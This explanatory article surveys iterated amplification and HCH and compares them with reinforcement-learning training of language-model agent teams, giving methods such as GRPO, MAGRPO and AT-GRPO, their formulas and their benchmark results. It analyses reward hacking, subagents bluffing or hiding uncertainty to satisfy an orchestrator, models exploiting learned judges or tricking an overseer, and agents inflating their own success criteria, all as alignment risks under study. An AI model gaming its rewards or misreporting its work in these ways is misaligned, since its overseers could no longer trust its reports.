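# Jointly training teams of language-model agents as a test of amplify-and-distill

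## What are amplify-and-distill and the joint training of agent teams?

Amplify-and-distill is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot perform or check for themselves. It alternates between two steps. In amplification, an overseer coordinates several copies of a model to produce a better answer than one copy would give alone. In distillation, the developer trains a single model to produce that better answer directly. The improved model then supplies the copies for the next round. The scheme is also called iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification (IDA).

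The joint training of agent teams is newer than amplify-and-distill and has a different origin. An agent team consists of several language-model agents that divide up a task and exchange messages, each with its own working context. Engineers first built such teams by writing instructions for each agent. Since 2025, researchers have also trained them with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the models according to how well the team's attempts score. These teams are much like the coordinated copies in the amplification step, so experiments on them can add measurements to a debate that has so far relied mostly on argument.

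### The amplification loop

Developers can train a model only on tasks where a person or a program can evaluate the results. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but neither can judge soon enough to be useful whether an economic policy is good. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out that developers then tend to use a proxy, such as how satisfied users report being, and that a model trained hard on the proxy may learn to manipulate the ratings. They propose instead to build a training signal for hard questions from answers to easier ones.

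They write H for the overseer, who is meant to be a human expert, and X for the model. One pass of the loop runs as follows:

1. H receives a hard question and thinks of a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the smaller question. H reads the answer and poses the next one, up to a fixed number.
3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developer trains X to predict H's final answer from the original question alone, without the intermediate steps.
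5. The loop starts again with the improved X.

The combined system of H and the copies is called Amplify^H(X). To reduce the human's workload, the developer also trains a second model to imitate H's splitting and combining, and uses that model to generate most of the training data.

The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H splits questions and weighs the replies, with no outside measure at any point. For something like a transit plan, this includes value judgements about cost, risk and who benefits. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, accordingly describe the combined answer, which a weaker system helps to produce and a stronger system then learns from, as an approximation of the correct one.

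In a small version of one of the 2018 tasks, a table links each of the numbers 1 to 8 to another: 1 points to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7, and so on. The task is to find the number reached by starting at 1 and following the pointers four times. H can look up one pointer at a time but never sees the whole table. H also knows that going four steps is the same as going two steps, then two more from the number reached.

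In the first round X answers at random, so asking it for "two steps from 1" doesn't help H answer the four-step question. But H can answer two-step questions alone. H looks up that 1 points to 3 and 3 points to 5, and answers 5. The developer trains X on many such answers from many different tables, until X can read a new table and give the two-step answer immediately.

In the second round H puts the four-step question to the improved model in two parts. One copy of X reports that two steps from 1 lead to 5. Another reports that two steps from 5 lead to 7. H answers 7, and the developer trains X to go straight from the four-step question to 7. Eight steps are now within H's reach. (In the actual experiments the rounds blurred into one another, because answering and training ran side by side.)

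### What the 2018 experiments found

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tried the loop on five tasks of this type. For each task, they wrote a short program to stand in for H and counted how often they had to call it during training.

| Task | Question for the model | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does a number end up after up to 63 steps? | Halve the number of steps | 7,000 |
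| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | Evaluate the two variables it depends on | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs matching a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the cluster containing a given point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
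| Shortest path | How far is one point in a directed network from another? | Find the first point on the way and ask the distance from there | 24,000 |

The comparison was ordinary supervised learning, in which the same kind of model trains on the correct answers. Amplification trained without those answers, apart from single facts that H could look up, and still learned all five tasks. It needed modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question, because the copies first have to generate the answers to learn from. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification used the thousands of queries to H shown in the table. The two figures count different things, because X also trained on a large number of answers that the loop produced. Amplification reduces the input needed from an outside expert, which is the scarce resource the method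 is meant to conserve.

Errors accumulated a little. In permutation powering, the only task for which Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy level by level, the overseer working with copies of X was slightly less accurate than X had been one level down, because one right answer depends on several right sub-answers. X in turn was always less accurate than the combined system it was imitating. Neither effect stopped X from learning. The experiments seem mainly to have established that a model can learn from a teacher built out of its own earlier answers without the process failing.

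They established little about the tasks the proposal is meant for. They involved no humans or language models. X was a transformer (the network design that language models also use) trained from scratch on short strings of made-up symbols. Every question had a known right answer and a known way of splitting it into subquestions, and the training questions already covered all the subquestions that H would ask. The authors acknowledge that this does not test whether people can break up messy real problems. They also expected many important applications to replace imitation with reinforcement learning, training X to maximise a reward based on the combined system's judgement.

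Their argument that real tasks can be broken into parts is an analogy with human organisations, which often outperform individuals. They say copies of a model should be easier to organise than people. The collaboration need not be efficient, because X can learn from ten copies even if they do only 10% better than one. The copies can work one after another, so tasks that are hard to do in parallel are no obstacle. And since each copy trains only to solve the problem in front of it, nobody has to manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences". Much of the later disagreement is about that last claim.

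### HCH and the worry about bureaucracy

If the loop ran forever and every round of training succeeded perfectly, X would answer every question exactly as H does with X's help, or X = Amplify^H(X). This limit is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". One can picture it as an endless tree in which a person answers a question with the help of assistants, and each assistant answers as that same person would with assistants of their own. HCH gives the proposal a target, which is for the trained model to reproduce the judgement of a particular person with unlimited help. Even sympathetic writers leave open whether such a tree would be very capable and whether it would stay faithful to the person's judgement.

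Critics have described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and expect it to fail as real ones do. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Lost Purposes* describes this kind of failure in human institutions, though it does not discuss HCH. He tells of one Soviet shoe factory that beat its quota by making lots of tiny shoes, and another that counted cut but unassembled leather as shoes. The officials above did not look closely, because they too wanted to report a quota exceeded. Yudkowsky argues that an organisation can reward only what it can measure today, which is usually some intermediate step, and that information and incentive are lost at each link between an action and its consequence. The essay gives no source for the shoe stories, but the argument does not depend on them.

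According to the 2018 argument, if bureaucracies fail because their members want different things, a tree of identical question-answerers should avoid that failure. Unlike the factory manager, a copy of X has no quota to meet or career to protect.

The critics think conflicting interests are only part of the trouble, and perhaps the smaller part. People who share a goal still struggle to divide a new problem into pieces that fit back together. Someone who does not know a subject often cannot tell a sound report from a plausible one, and if they ask another assistant to judge, they face the same difficulty with its answer. If the person at the top states the question badly, no one below is in a position to correct it. Persuasive answers are also passed up the tree more easily than correct but dull ones, so a large enough tree might deliver mainly persuasive answers to the top even if every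 member is honest.

Defenders reply that HCH could spend nearly all of its effort on redundancy and checking, with separate groups criticising one another's work. That helps only if H knows what to check for. The central question is therefore whether hierarchies fail mainly because interests clash or mainly because each level can know only so much about the level below. How the developer trains the copies also matters, because rewarding an agent whenever the level above approves its report is quite close to giving it a quota.

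### Agent teams, prompted and trained

In the most common kind of agent team, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, starts other agents, the subagents, and sends each a written assignment. Each subagent works in its own context, where it may search the web, read files or run code, and then returns a report. The orchestrator usually sees only the reports and assembles the final answer from them, so it won't learn what a subagent left out unless it asks again.

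These teams can be large. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field up to May 2026, cites the Chinese company Moonshot's figures for its Kimi K2.5 model: up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps on one task. For the next version, K2.6, Moonshot gave figures of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Zhang divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start a subagent, which agent to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop.

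A developer can shape those decisions by prompting or by training. Prompting changes the models' instructions but not their weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour). If subagents keep reporting that a program passes tests they have not run, an engineer who notices can add an instruction to run the tests first, but the subagents may not comply. In training, the developer runs the team on many tasks, scores the results, and changes the weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to identify the false reports, provided that they lower the score. Joint training updates the models in every role, while orchestrator-only training keeps the subagents' weights fixed.

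A company can sell a product with subagents without having trained them to work together. Zhang considers Kimi the clearest public case of an orchestrator trained for that role. OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their coding products, Codex and Claude Code, run agents in parallel, but in the public material Zhang reviewed, they do not disclose whether they train for coordination. The research is also new, with nearly all the work on Zhang's timeline appearing within about eighteen months.

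### Rollouts, rewards and GRPO

Reinforcement learning for a language model starts from a rollout, which is one complete attempt at a task. When a single model answers a mathematics problem, the rollout is its written reasoning and final answer. A team's rollout consists of every agent's actions and messages. Each rollout receives a reward, a number that measures how well the attempt went. An outcome reward depends only on the final result.

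A reward alone is hard to interpret, since a score of 0.5 may be excellent on one task and poor on another. Training methods therefore use the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout scored than comparable rollouts. The update makes the choices in that rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

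The methods differ in where the comparison comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older and still common method, trains a second network to estimate how well the model should be expected to do. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does away with that network and has the model attempt the same task several times. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces GRPO to DeepSeekMath, an earlier paper in the line of work from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and notes that it usually needs far more attempts per task than PPO, because each attempt's advantage rests entirely on how its peers did. For attempt i in a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage is

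Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. Suppose that a model tries a problem 16 times and is right four times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the group teaches the model nothing. GRPO also restrains each update, by capping how much credit it gives for making an attempt more likely and by penalising the model for drifting far from a reference version of itself.

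The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The company trained a base model with GRPO, using 16 attempts per question and no worked examples. A simple program computed the reward by checking the final answer or running code against tests, and correct formatting earned a further reward. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write longer reasoning, re-examine its steps and try alternative approaches, although the reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. This gives some reason to hope that agents in a team could likewise learn to check one another's work when trained on a score for the final outcome.

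The same paper reports that DeepSeek-AI did not use learned judges (neural networks that score answers) for reasoning tasks, because it had observed that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. It did use one for general helpfulness, where no program can check the answer, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer exposure risked the same problem. This is a warning for amplify-and-distill, which is meant mostly for tasks that no program can check.

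Most of the multi-agent papers that Zhang collected use GRPO by default, usually adapted to several agents. A team's rollout may contain thousands of steps by dozens of agents, with a single score at the end. Training ought to make false or incomplete reports rarer if they lower that score. But if a subagent can satisfy the orchestrator, or the orchestrator can satisfy the judge, with less work than the task takes, training ought to make that more common. Does training in practice remove the coordination failures that prompting leaves, or does it reward new ones? And are trained teams similar enough to amplify-and-distill for the answer to be evidence for or against that proposal?

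## Where does the comparison between the two hold, and where does it break?

Most parts of amplify-and-distill have a rough counterpart in a jointly trained team. The match is closest when all the agents in the team share one set of weights, which is the case shown in the table. As before, H is the human overseer or a stand-in for one, and X is the model.

| Amplify-and-distill | Jointly trained team | How close |
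|---|---|---|
| H splits the question and combines the replies | The orchestrator divides the task and assembles the answer | Same job, but training also changes the orchestrator's standards |
| Copies of X | Subagents | Close |
| Subquestions and subanswers | Assignments and reports | Close |
| H's combined answer | The team's final output | Same position, but the first is a target to imitate and the second is an attempt to score |
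| X learns to predict the combined answer | High-scoring behaviour becomes more likely in every role | Different |
| The next round uses the improved X | The next rollout uses the updated weights | Close |
| The limit is HCH | The limit is whatever behaviour scores best | Different |

The comparison holds best for the cycle as a whole. Every update to shared weights improves all the copies at once, so the next rollout starts with better helpers, just as H could answer longer pointer questions once X had learned the shorter ones.

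What a team result implies for the original proposal depends on how the two differ. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) faced a similar gap between the test and the real case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. To study how people might supervise models much smarter than themselves, they tested a weak model supervising a stronger one. They listed ways in which the test departed from the real case and the direction in which each would push the result. For example, their strong models had already read a great deal of human-level work, which may have made human-level ability artificially easy to bring out. Agent teams probably have a similar advantage, since their models have read plenty about how people delegate and report.

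### Imitating a process or optimising an outcome

The two differ most in where the training signal comes from. Most team training rewards a final answer that a program can check. The 2018 amplify-and-distill loop has no outside score, which is why Christiano and colleagues say a human must take part.

Expert iteration, an older method, uses the same loop with an outside score added. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced the method, which pairs a slow expert, typically a search through possible moves, with a fast apprentice, a neural network. In the board game Hex, the search looks ahead from a position, using the network's quick guesses to decide which moves to explore. The network then learns to imitate the moves the search chose, and the improved network guides the next search. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, works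 in much the same way, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains.

AlphaZero's training is amplification followed by distillation, except that the rules of the game supply the search's objective. Christiano and colleagues say the key difference in their own method is that it has no such objective. AlphaZero is therefore strong evidence that a model can keep improving by imitating a slower process built around itself, but it provides no evidence that a person's judgement can replace the rules.

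*The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI-assisted reasoning, explains why the source of the signal matters. One can trust a system for its outcomes, because it has scored well on similar tasks before, or for its process, because each step makes sense and the steps fit together. Engineers had the second kind of reason to expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work, since its modules and deployment plan were well understood. Outcomes can't justify trust where nobody can measure them, and Ought expects sufficiently capable systems to game whatever measure their developers use.

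Ought also warns that when a whole system is trained on outcomes, its parts may not do what they appear to do. MuZero, another game-playing program, has three networks, one of which appears to be a model of how the game unfolds. But training tunes all three together for reward, so that network need not represent the game in a way a person could interpret. Ought expects the same wherever developers divide the work sensibly among parts and then optimise the whole system for one score. The problem is harder to notice in an agent team because the parts communicate in ordinary language, and a report can still read normally after training has changed what it conveys.

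Suppose an orchestrator asks a subagent for a factory's annual output, two sources disagree, and the orchestrator tends to give up when a report is uncertain. If the subagent reports the disagreement, the team scores 0. If it states one figure as fact, and that figure is right half the time, the team averages 0.5. Outcome training therefore favours hiding the disagreement, at least until the orchestrator learns to handle uncertainty. In amplification, the training target for the same subquestion is the answer H would give after consulting more copies, and a careful H would report the disagreement.

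Everitt and colleagues' causal diagrams show this more generally. In supervised learning, including the supervised version of amplification, the system's answer has no influence on the target that the developer compares it with. In reinforcement learning, an action changes the state of the environment, and that state determines the reward. The same is true of a subagent in an outcome-trained team, because its report affects what the orchestrator does next, and the reward depends on that. Outcome training can work because the most useful report is often also the most informative one, but it rewards the subagent for the report's effect, not for how informative the report is.

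The case for supervising process also has weak points. If H has a blind spot, imitation copies it, whereas training on a reliable score would correct it. Ought concedes that end-to-end training beat the more structured systems that machine vision and language processing began with. Distillation also loses some of the assurance that supervising process provides. Christiano and colleagues discard the hierarchy after training and expect X to solve problems in its own way, perhaps with shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. H's process therefore gives direct assurance about the answers X learned from, but only indirect assurance about how X computes new ones.

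### Amplification with a reward added

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) analyses one of the intermediate versions, which trains the model on three objectives at once. The model learns to imitate the combined answers of H and copies of the model, as before. It is also rewarded for how well H performs in some environment when using its answers. Finally, it is trained to avoid any catastrophic behaviour that H, with the model's help, can find in it.

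Amplify-and-distill without the imitation and oversight, and with a model in place of H, is close to an outcome-trained team in which subagents earn reward for how well the orchestrator does with their reports. Hubinger's analysis of the reward therefore applies fairly directly to such a team.

He argues that training still heads towards HCH if the developer phases out the reward, but towards whatever behaviour dominates in the environment if the developer phases out the imitation. He thinks that behaviour is usually much harder to understand. He would mostly end training on imitation. Another option is to keep the reward but limit the model to a fixed distance from HCH. GRPO similarly penalises drift from a reference model, but this only limits how far the behaviour moves and does not tie it to any person's judgement.

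Hubinger expects the reward to affect honesty in both directions. Learning to present information so that H can use it could make the model more transparent, but the same pressure could teach it to trick H. He also expects even a partial reward to work against what he calls myopia, where a model chooses its output by closeness to a fixed standard rather than by its consequences. Losing myopia can do harm even without an outside reward, because a model that chooses outputs for their consequences might give H simpler and less useful answers to make H easier to predict.

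He also describes a variant that keeps the reward away from the question-answerer. The developer trains a separate agent by reinforcement learning, and the question-answerer learns only to help H predict what that agent will do and how the environment will respond. The developer then discards the agent. Training two models costs more, and the agent could do damage before it is discarded. In a team where one set of weights plays every role, the reward also trains the question-answerer.

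In 2020, no experiments supported these arguments. Researchers can now use trained teams to observe the end of the range where reward dominates. Christiano and colleagues had in mind a reinforcement-learning version of amplify-and-distill, and teams rewarded by a learned judge come closer to it than teams rewarded by a program.

### Human feedback at every level

Reinforcement learning can reward each step of a task instead of only the final outcome. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did this with human feedback in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). An algorithm cut a novel into chunks. A version of GPT-3 summarised each chunk, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had summarised the whole book. People wrote sample summaries and chose the better of two, and the researchers trained the model to produce what people preferred. The raters judged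 each summary only against the text it directly summarised, and no reward passed between levels, so a chunk summary was not rewarded for making the summary above it look good.

Wu and colleagues regard this as a specific case of iterated amplification, with the division of the task fixed in advance. The result is old and the models were small compared with today's, but few later experiments have followed the proposal more closely in having people supply the standard at every level. The experiment partly succeeded. Raters gave more than 5% of the best model's book summaries a 6 out of 7, a score that some human-written summaries also received, but the average was well below human work. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the individual steps because errors from each level carried upwards. Training on the full tree was no better than training on one second-level summary and its 10 to 13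 chunks, and the final full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it.

Some errors came from splitting the book into chunks. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice* a character is asked for "their hand". The rest of the chapter makes clear that this means a dance, but the model was given only the chunk and reported a marriage proposal. Small hints spread over many chapters could also be lost, because each was too minor to include in a chapter summary.

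No agent had anything to gain from these mistakes, so the mistakes support the critics who think hierarchies fail because each level knows too little about the one below. But a fixed algorithm made the cuts, and an H who could ask "what does 'hand' mean here?" might have caught the error. Wu and colleagues did not distil the process into one model, partly because that model would have had to read an entire book at once.

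### Depth, and models that call themselves

Most trained teams delegate only once, from an orchestrator to subagents that cannot delegate further, whereas HCH is an infinite tree of delegation. The original amplify-and-distill loop also splits a task only once per round, but it gains depth over successive rounds because each distillation trains a model to answer alone as the whole team does. A one-level team that trains its roles without this distillation step does not gain depth this way, so its results describe what happens between two neighbouring levels of the tree.

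Recursive language models have more levels. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines them formally. When the model writes a call, its current context pauses and a new copy starts with only the subproblem. When the copy finishes, only its answer returns to the paused context. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, used such calls for very long inputs. Rather than reading the whole input, the model writes code that cuts the text into pieces and runs further calls on them. In a small experiment, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 filtered records of a much larger model doing this, training only the top-level role. The small model's scores rose by a median of 28% across four tasks. This is a kind of distillation, but it taught the small model to delegate, whereas the distillation step in amplify-and-distill teaches a model to work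 without delegates.

The closest relative with reinforcement learning is probably the method that Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, introduced. One set of weights acts at every node of the tree, and any copy may start more copies, up to a depth limit. Each node earns its own reward:

reward = own success + λ × (share of its direct subtasks that succeeded)

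The constant λ sets the size of a bonus for useful delegation, and the researchers left it at zero where the model already delegated enough. A program judged each subtask in a synthetic crafting game, and a language model did so in web research and long-document tasks.

In the crafting game, training used only medium-difficulty tasks, with up to six levels of delegation. The recursive agent then succeeded on 88% of hard tasks, compared with 20% for a single agent that had the same training tasks and ample context. On 50 held-out web research questions, the recursive agent answered 40% correctly and the single agent 24%, but the recursive agent took about 18 times as long on the questions that both got right. So training can make delegation useful at several levels, at least where subtasks resemble smaller versions of the main task, as they mostly did here.

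In the same work, success in the crafting game fell from 89% to 79% when subagents were rewarded only for the top-level result instead of their own. Local feedback, which is closer in spirit to amplification, therefore worked better. But when the bonus depended on the number of successful subtasks instead of the share, the model started launching many easy and unnecessary ones, and success collapsed after about 40 training steps. This happened even though the agents were copies with identical weights and nobody had given them conflicting goals.

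In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) had the model judge its own work on subtasks. Before delegating a subtask, the parent agent writes a weighted list of success criteria, which stays fixed while the child agent works. A separate run of the same model then scores the result. Because the same model writes the criteria and does the work, Lyu and colleagues worried that the two would drift together, raising scores without improving the work. They therefore trained the model to write criteria that agree with outside verdicts. The model attempts the same subtask several times, a program or another language model labels each attempt a success or a failure, and the parent's criteria earn more reward when they rank the successes higher.

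The harder benchmark was a text-based world in which agents must coordinate over shared resources. Gandhi and colleagues' method succeeded on 51.9% of its tasks. Scoring by the model's own criteria, without outside verdicts, gave 51.1%, though untrained criteria did help a little in the crafting game. Training the criteria against outside verdicts raised success to 60.3%, and adding a reward for delegating a large share of a solved task raised it to 65.1%. These results come from a 4-billion-parameter model and two synthetic benchmarks, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that a tree of copies cannot be left to define success for itself. In amplify-and-distill, H is supposed to supply the outside standard, and these results are a reason to keep a person in that role. The method also resembles the Soviet factory in that a child can earn positive credit for satisfying its parent's criteria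 even when the whole task fails.

Amplification also assumes that each copy answers its question independently. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a related design choice by training models on the same worked solutions, showing one the entire written record and the other only the current subproblem. On problems like those in training, the model with the full record needed more examples but caught up. On solutions only modestly longer than those in training, its accuracy collapsed, while the isolated model stayed accurate. The full record contains shortcuts that a model can learn. For instance, an inner result may equal the final answer throughout the training data, and a model that sees this result can learn to copy it without solving the problem.

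This favours separate contexts for both agent teams and amplification. But separate contexts don't make the copies fully independent, because an outcome reward can still shape a subagent's weights according to what the level above tends to accept. They also sometimes hide text that the subagent needs, as the marriage proposal shows.

### What team-training results could change

Given these differences, the same finding can matter a lot for one part of the proposal and hardly at all for another.

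- If trained teams reliably beat a single model given the same computation, that supports the assumption that coordinated copies can produce answers worth learning from.
- If subagents keep omitting or misunderstanding things even when honest, complete reports would earn more reward, that weakens the proposal, because copies with a common goal would still be losing information between levels.
- If outcome rewards teach subagents to bluff or to satisfy the orchestrator, that counts against versions of amplification that add a reward. Pure imitation is mostly unaffected.
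- If teams become honest when a program checks the final answer, that shows honest coordination is learnable. It gives little assurance about the uncheckable tasks that the proposal is for.
- Results from one-level teams leave open how errors build up in a deep tree. Trained recursive models can test that.
- No result from a team without a human standard can settle whether H's judgement is a good one to copy, or whether HCH would stay faithful to it.

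## How is a whole team trained on one shared result?

The meaning of any such finding depends on how training turns the team's single score into changes in each agent. When a team gives a wrong answer, the orchestrator may have asked for the wrong thing, a subagent may have misread a table, or the question may have been too hard, but the score is 0 in each case. Most methods give every agent the same credit and focus on keeping training stable, while a smaller number try to work out what each agent contributed.

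### One reward and many partial views

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. This is a standard model of a cooperative game in which no player sees the whole board. It has the following parts:

- a set of n agents
- a state, which covers everything relevant to the task, including things no agent can see, such as what the user has in mind
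- an observation for each agent at each turn, which here is its prompt and reveals only part of the state
- an action for each agent at each turn, which here is a complete written response
- a rule for how the agents' combined actions change the state
- one reward at each turn, which depends on the combined actions and is the same for everyone
- a limit H on the number of turns

Each agent i has a policy πᵢ that chooses its response from what that agent has seen and written so far. The aim is to find the set of policies that maximises the expected total reward:

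J(π₁, …, πₙ) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(H−1)]

Liu and colleagues use a small game to explain why they prefer one shared reward to a separate reward for each agent. Two agents each choose A or B. The team earns 10 if both choose A, 7 if they choose differently and 0 if both choose B. Suppose the developer splits the earnings so that each agent gets 5 when both choose A, and when they differ, the one that chose B gets 6 and the other gets 1. Each agent then earns more by choosing differently from its partner, getting 6 rather than 5 if the partner chooses A and 1 rather than 0 if the partner chooses B. The team therefore settles on a mismatch worth 7. If both agents receive the full team reward, neither gains by moving away from the outcome worth 10.

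A shared reward thus removes the clash of interests, but each agent still knows only part of the situation.

The standard model also assumes a fixed set of agents, but an orchestrator starts agents while it works. Zhang extends the model with actions that create and end agents. He observes informally that the team's score may not show whether starting a particular agent was a good decision.

### Comparing like with like

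GRPO judges an attempt by comparing its score with those of other attempts at the same prompt, but in a team the prompts soon differ. *Stronger Together* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coder and a tester who improve a program over several turns. The two have different prompts from the start. By the second turn, the coder's prompt also differs between rollouts, because it contains the coder's first program and the tester's first tests. One coder may have an almost correct program to repair and another a hopeless one, so their scores are poor evidence of which wrote the better repair.

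The method that Liu and colleagues introduced, multi-agent GRPO or MAGRPO, compares whole teams instead. The developer runs the team G times on one task. For rollout g at turn t, the return R is the sum of the team's rewards from that turn to the end, and the advantage is

A(g, t) = R(g, t) − mean of R(1, t), …, R(G, t)

Every agent's response at that turn receives this advantage. Unlike standard GRPO, MAGRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, cap the updates or penalise drift from the original model. Each agent has its own weights, and after training it acts on its own prompt alone.

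Liu and colleagues tested the method on writing and coding. In one writing task, two 1.7-billion-parameter models summarised a Reddit post, one briefly and one in detail. The trained pair reached 94.5% of the maximum return, compared with 36.7% for a single 4-billion-parameter model and under 24% for pairs that the researchers prompted but did not train. But the reward measured the summaries' lengths, shared vocabulary and use of transition words, so the result mainly shows that a pair can learn to meet formatting targets together.

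The coding task is more informative. One 3-billion-parameter model wrote a helper function while another wrote the main function, and neither saw the other's code. On problems chosen or written because they split well into two functions, the untrained pair passed 40.1% of the tests and the trained pair passed 71.2%. A single 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same task passed 66.7%. On the standard HumanEval problems, many of which can hardly be split this way, the trained pair passed 61.6% and the trained single model passed 65.6%.

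Zhao and colleagues restore the like-for-like comparison with agent- and turn-wise GRPO, or AT-GRPO. (The version published at ICLR 2026 is titled *Stronger-MAS*.) At each turn, each agent writes K responses to the same prompt (K = 4 in the experiments). The environment scores the responses, and AT-GRPO computes their advantages by comparing these scores. The rollout then continues from the highest-scoring response.

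The score for agent i combines a team reward with one for its own role:

rᵢ = α × team reward + local rewardᵢ

The researchers set α to 1. In the coding team, the team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The tester's local reward is the share of its own tests that a known correct program passes, which stops the tester from writing impossible tests. AT-GRPO therefore relies on local rewards as well as the shared result. It also needs a score for every candidate response partway through a task, and programs can compute these scores much more easily for code or puzzles than for a policy recommendation.

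The table gives the success rates with an 8-billion-parameter model. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Plan-Path involves finding a route through a grid.

| Task | Trained single agent | Prompted team | Trained team, shared weights | Trained team, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 14.0% | 16.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Plan-Path | 47.0% | 71.0% | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.7% | 28.0% | 30.3% | 33.1% |
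| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 18.3% | 36.6% | 50.0% | 57.0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 54.8% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.6% |

The comparison with the single agent gives the teams an advantage, at least in coding and mathematics, because the single agent answered in one turn and the teams had up to four. Comparing the trained teams with the prompted team is a fairer way to measure the effect of training. Gains over the prompted team range from 80 points or more on Sokoban to almost nothing on OlympiadBench.

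Another test on Plan-Path, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, suggests that the agents learned to work with their specific teammates. The team solved 16% of the tasks when Zhao and colleagues trained the two roles separately and then combined them, and 96% when they trained the roles together. In the jointly trained teams, one agent learned to write a correct search algorithm, and the other learned to interpret its output and fix the final list of moves.

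### Agents that act more or less often

A fair comparison between teams can still suit some agents badly. Agents in the same team act different numbers of times, and an agent may act mostly in rollouts that go well or mostly in ones that go badly. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make the updates to such an agent too large.

If a search team runs five rollouts and only one succeeds, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. GRPO therefore gives every action in the successful rollout an advantage of +2 and every action in the others −0.5. If the search agent acts four times in the successful rollout and once in each of the four failures, it receives +2 four times and −0.5 four times, which pushes it strongly towards whatever it did in the successful rollout.

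Feng and colleagues work out how much this inflates the training signal. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation over the rollouts, and let μₖ and σₖ be the same quantities over the actions of agent k only. The average squared size of that agent's updates then grows by a factor of roughly

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

In the example, μₖ and σₖ are both 0.5, and the factor is about 2.1. The remedy is to give each agent an advantage based on its own statistics:

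A = (R − μₖ) / σₖ

The search agent now receives +1 for each action in the successful rollout and −1 for each action in a failed one, and the factor falls to 1.

The researchers compared per-agent normalisation with ordinary GRPO on two kinds of team. In mathematics, a solver proposed answers and a verifier accepted them or sent them back. In web-style question answering, a verifier decided whether to call a search agent or an answering agent. Per-agent normalisation raised average accuracy by about 3.2 points in mathematics and 5.3 points in search, and it removed most of the spikes in the size of the updates.

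Most of the gain in search came from one configuration, which used 7-billion-parameter models with separate weights. Under ordinary GRPO, that team learned to stop calling its search agent, and accuracy fell to 28.0%, compared with 43.8% under the new method and 42.1% for a trained single agent. In the other three search configurations, the gain averaged less than 2 points. So the method is probably mainly useful for preventing an occasional severe failure. Feng and colleagues also say that the method does not settle which agent deserves the credit.

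### Changing one agent at a time

Training also changes each agent's partners. If a subagent starts to write shorter reports, an orchestrator that has learned to read long ones may perform worse, even though its own weights haven't changed. Updating all the agents at once can make these effects hard to control. One alternative is to train in stages, updating each agent once per stage while the others stay fixed.

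The way of doing this that takes the least compute is to collect rollouts once at the start of the stage and use them for every agent. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify a problem with this in *TeamTR*. By the time the developer reaches the third agent, the first two have changed, and the rollouts show how the team used to behave. In a team of n agents, the i-th update is affected by i − 1 earlier changes. These total n(n − 1)/2 over the stage, or 28 for a team of eight, so the potential harm grows with the square of the team's size.

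TeamTR collects new rollouts after every update, so that each agent trains on the behaviour of its current partners. It also limits how far each agent can move. The limit δ applies to the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here the agent's likely messages before and after the update. The improvement over one stage is then at least

Σ Lᵢ − c × Σ √δᵢ − estimation error

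where Lᵢ is the estimated gain from updating agent i, and c is a constant. The penalty now grows in proportion to the number of agents.

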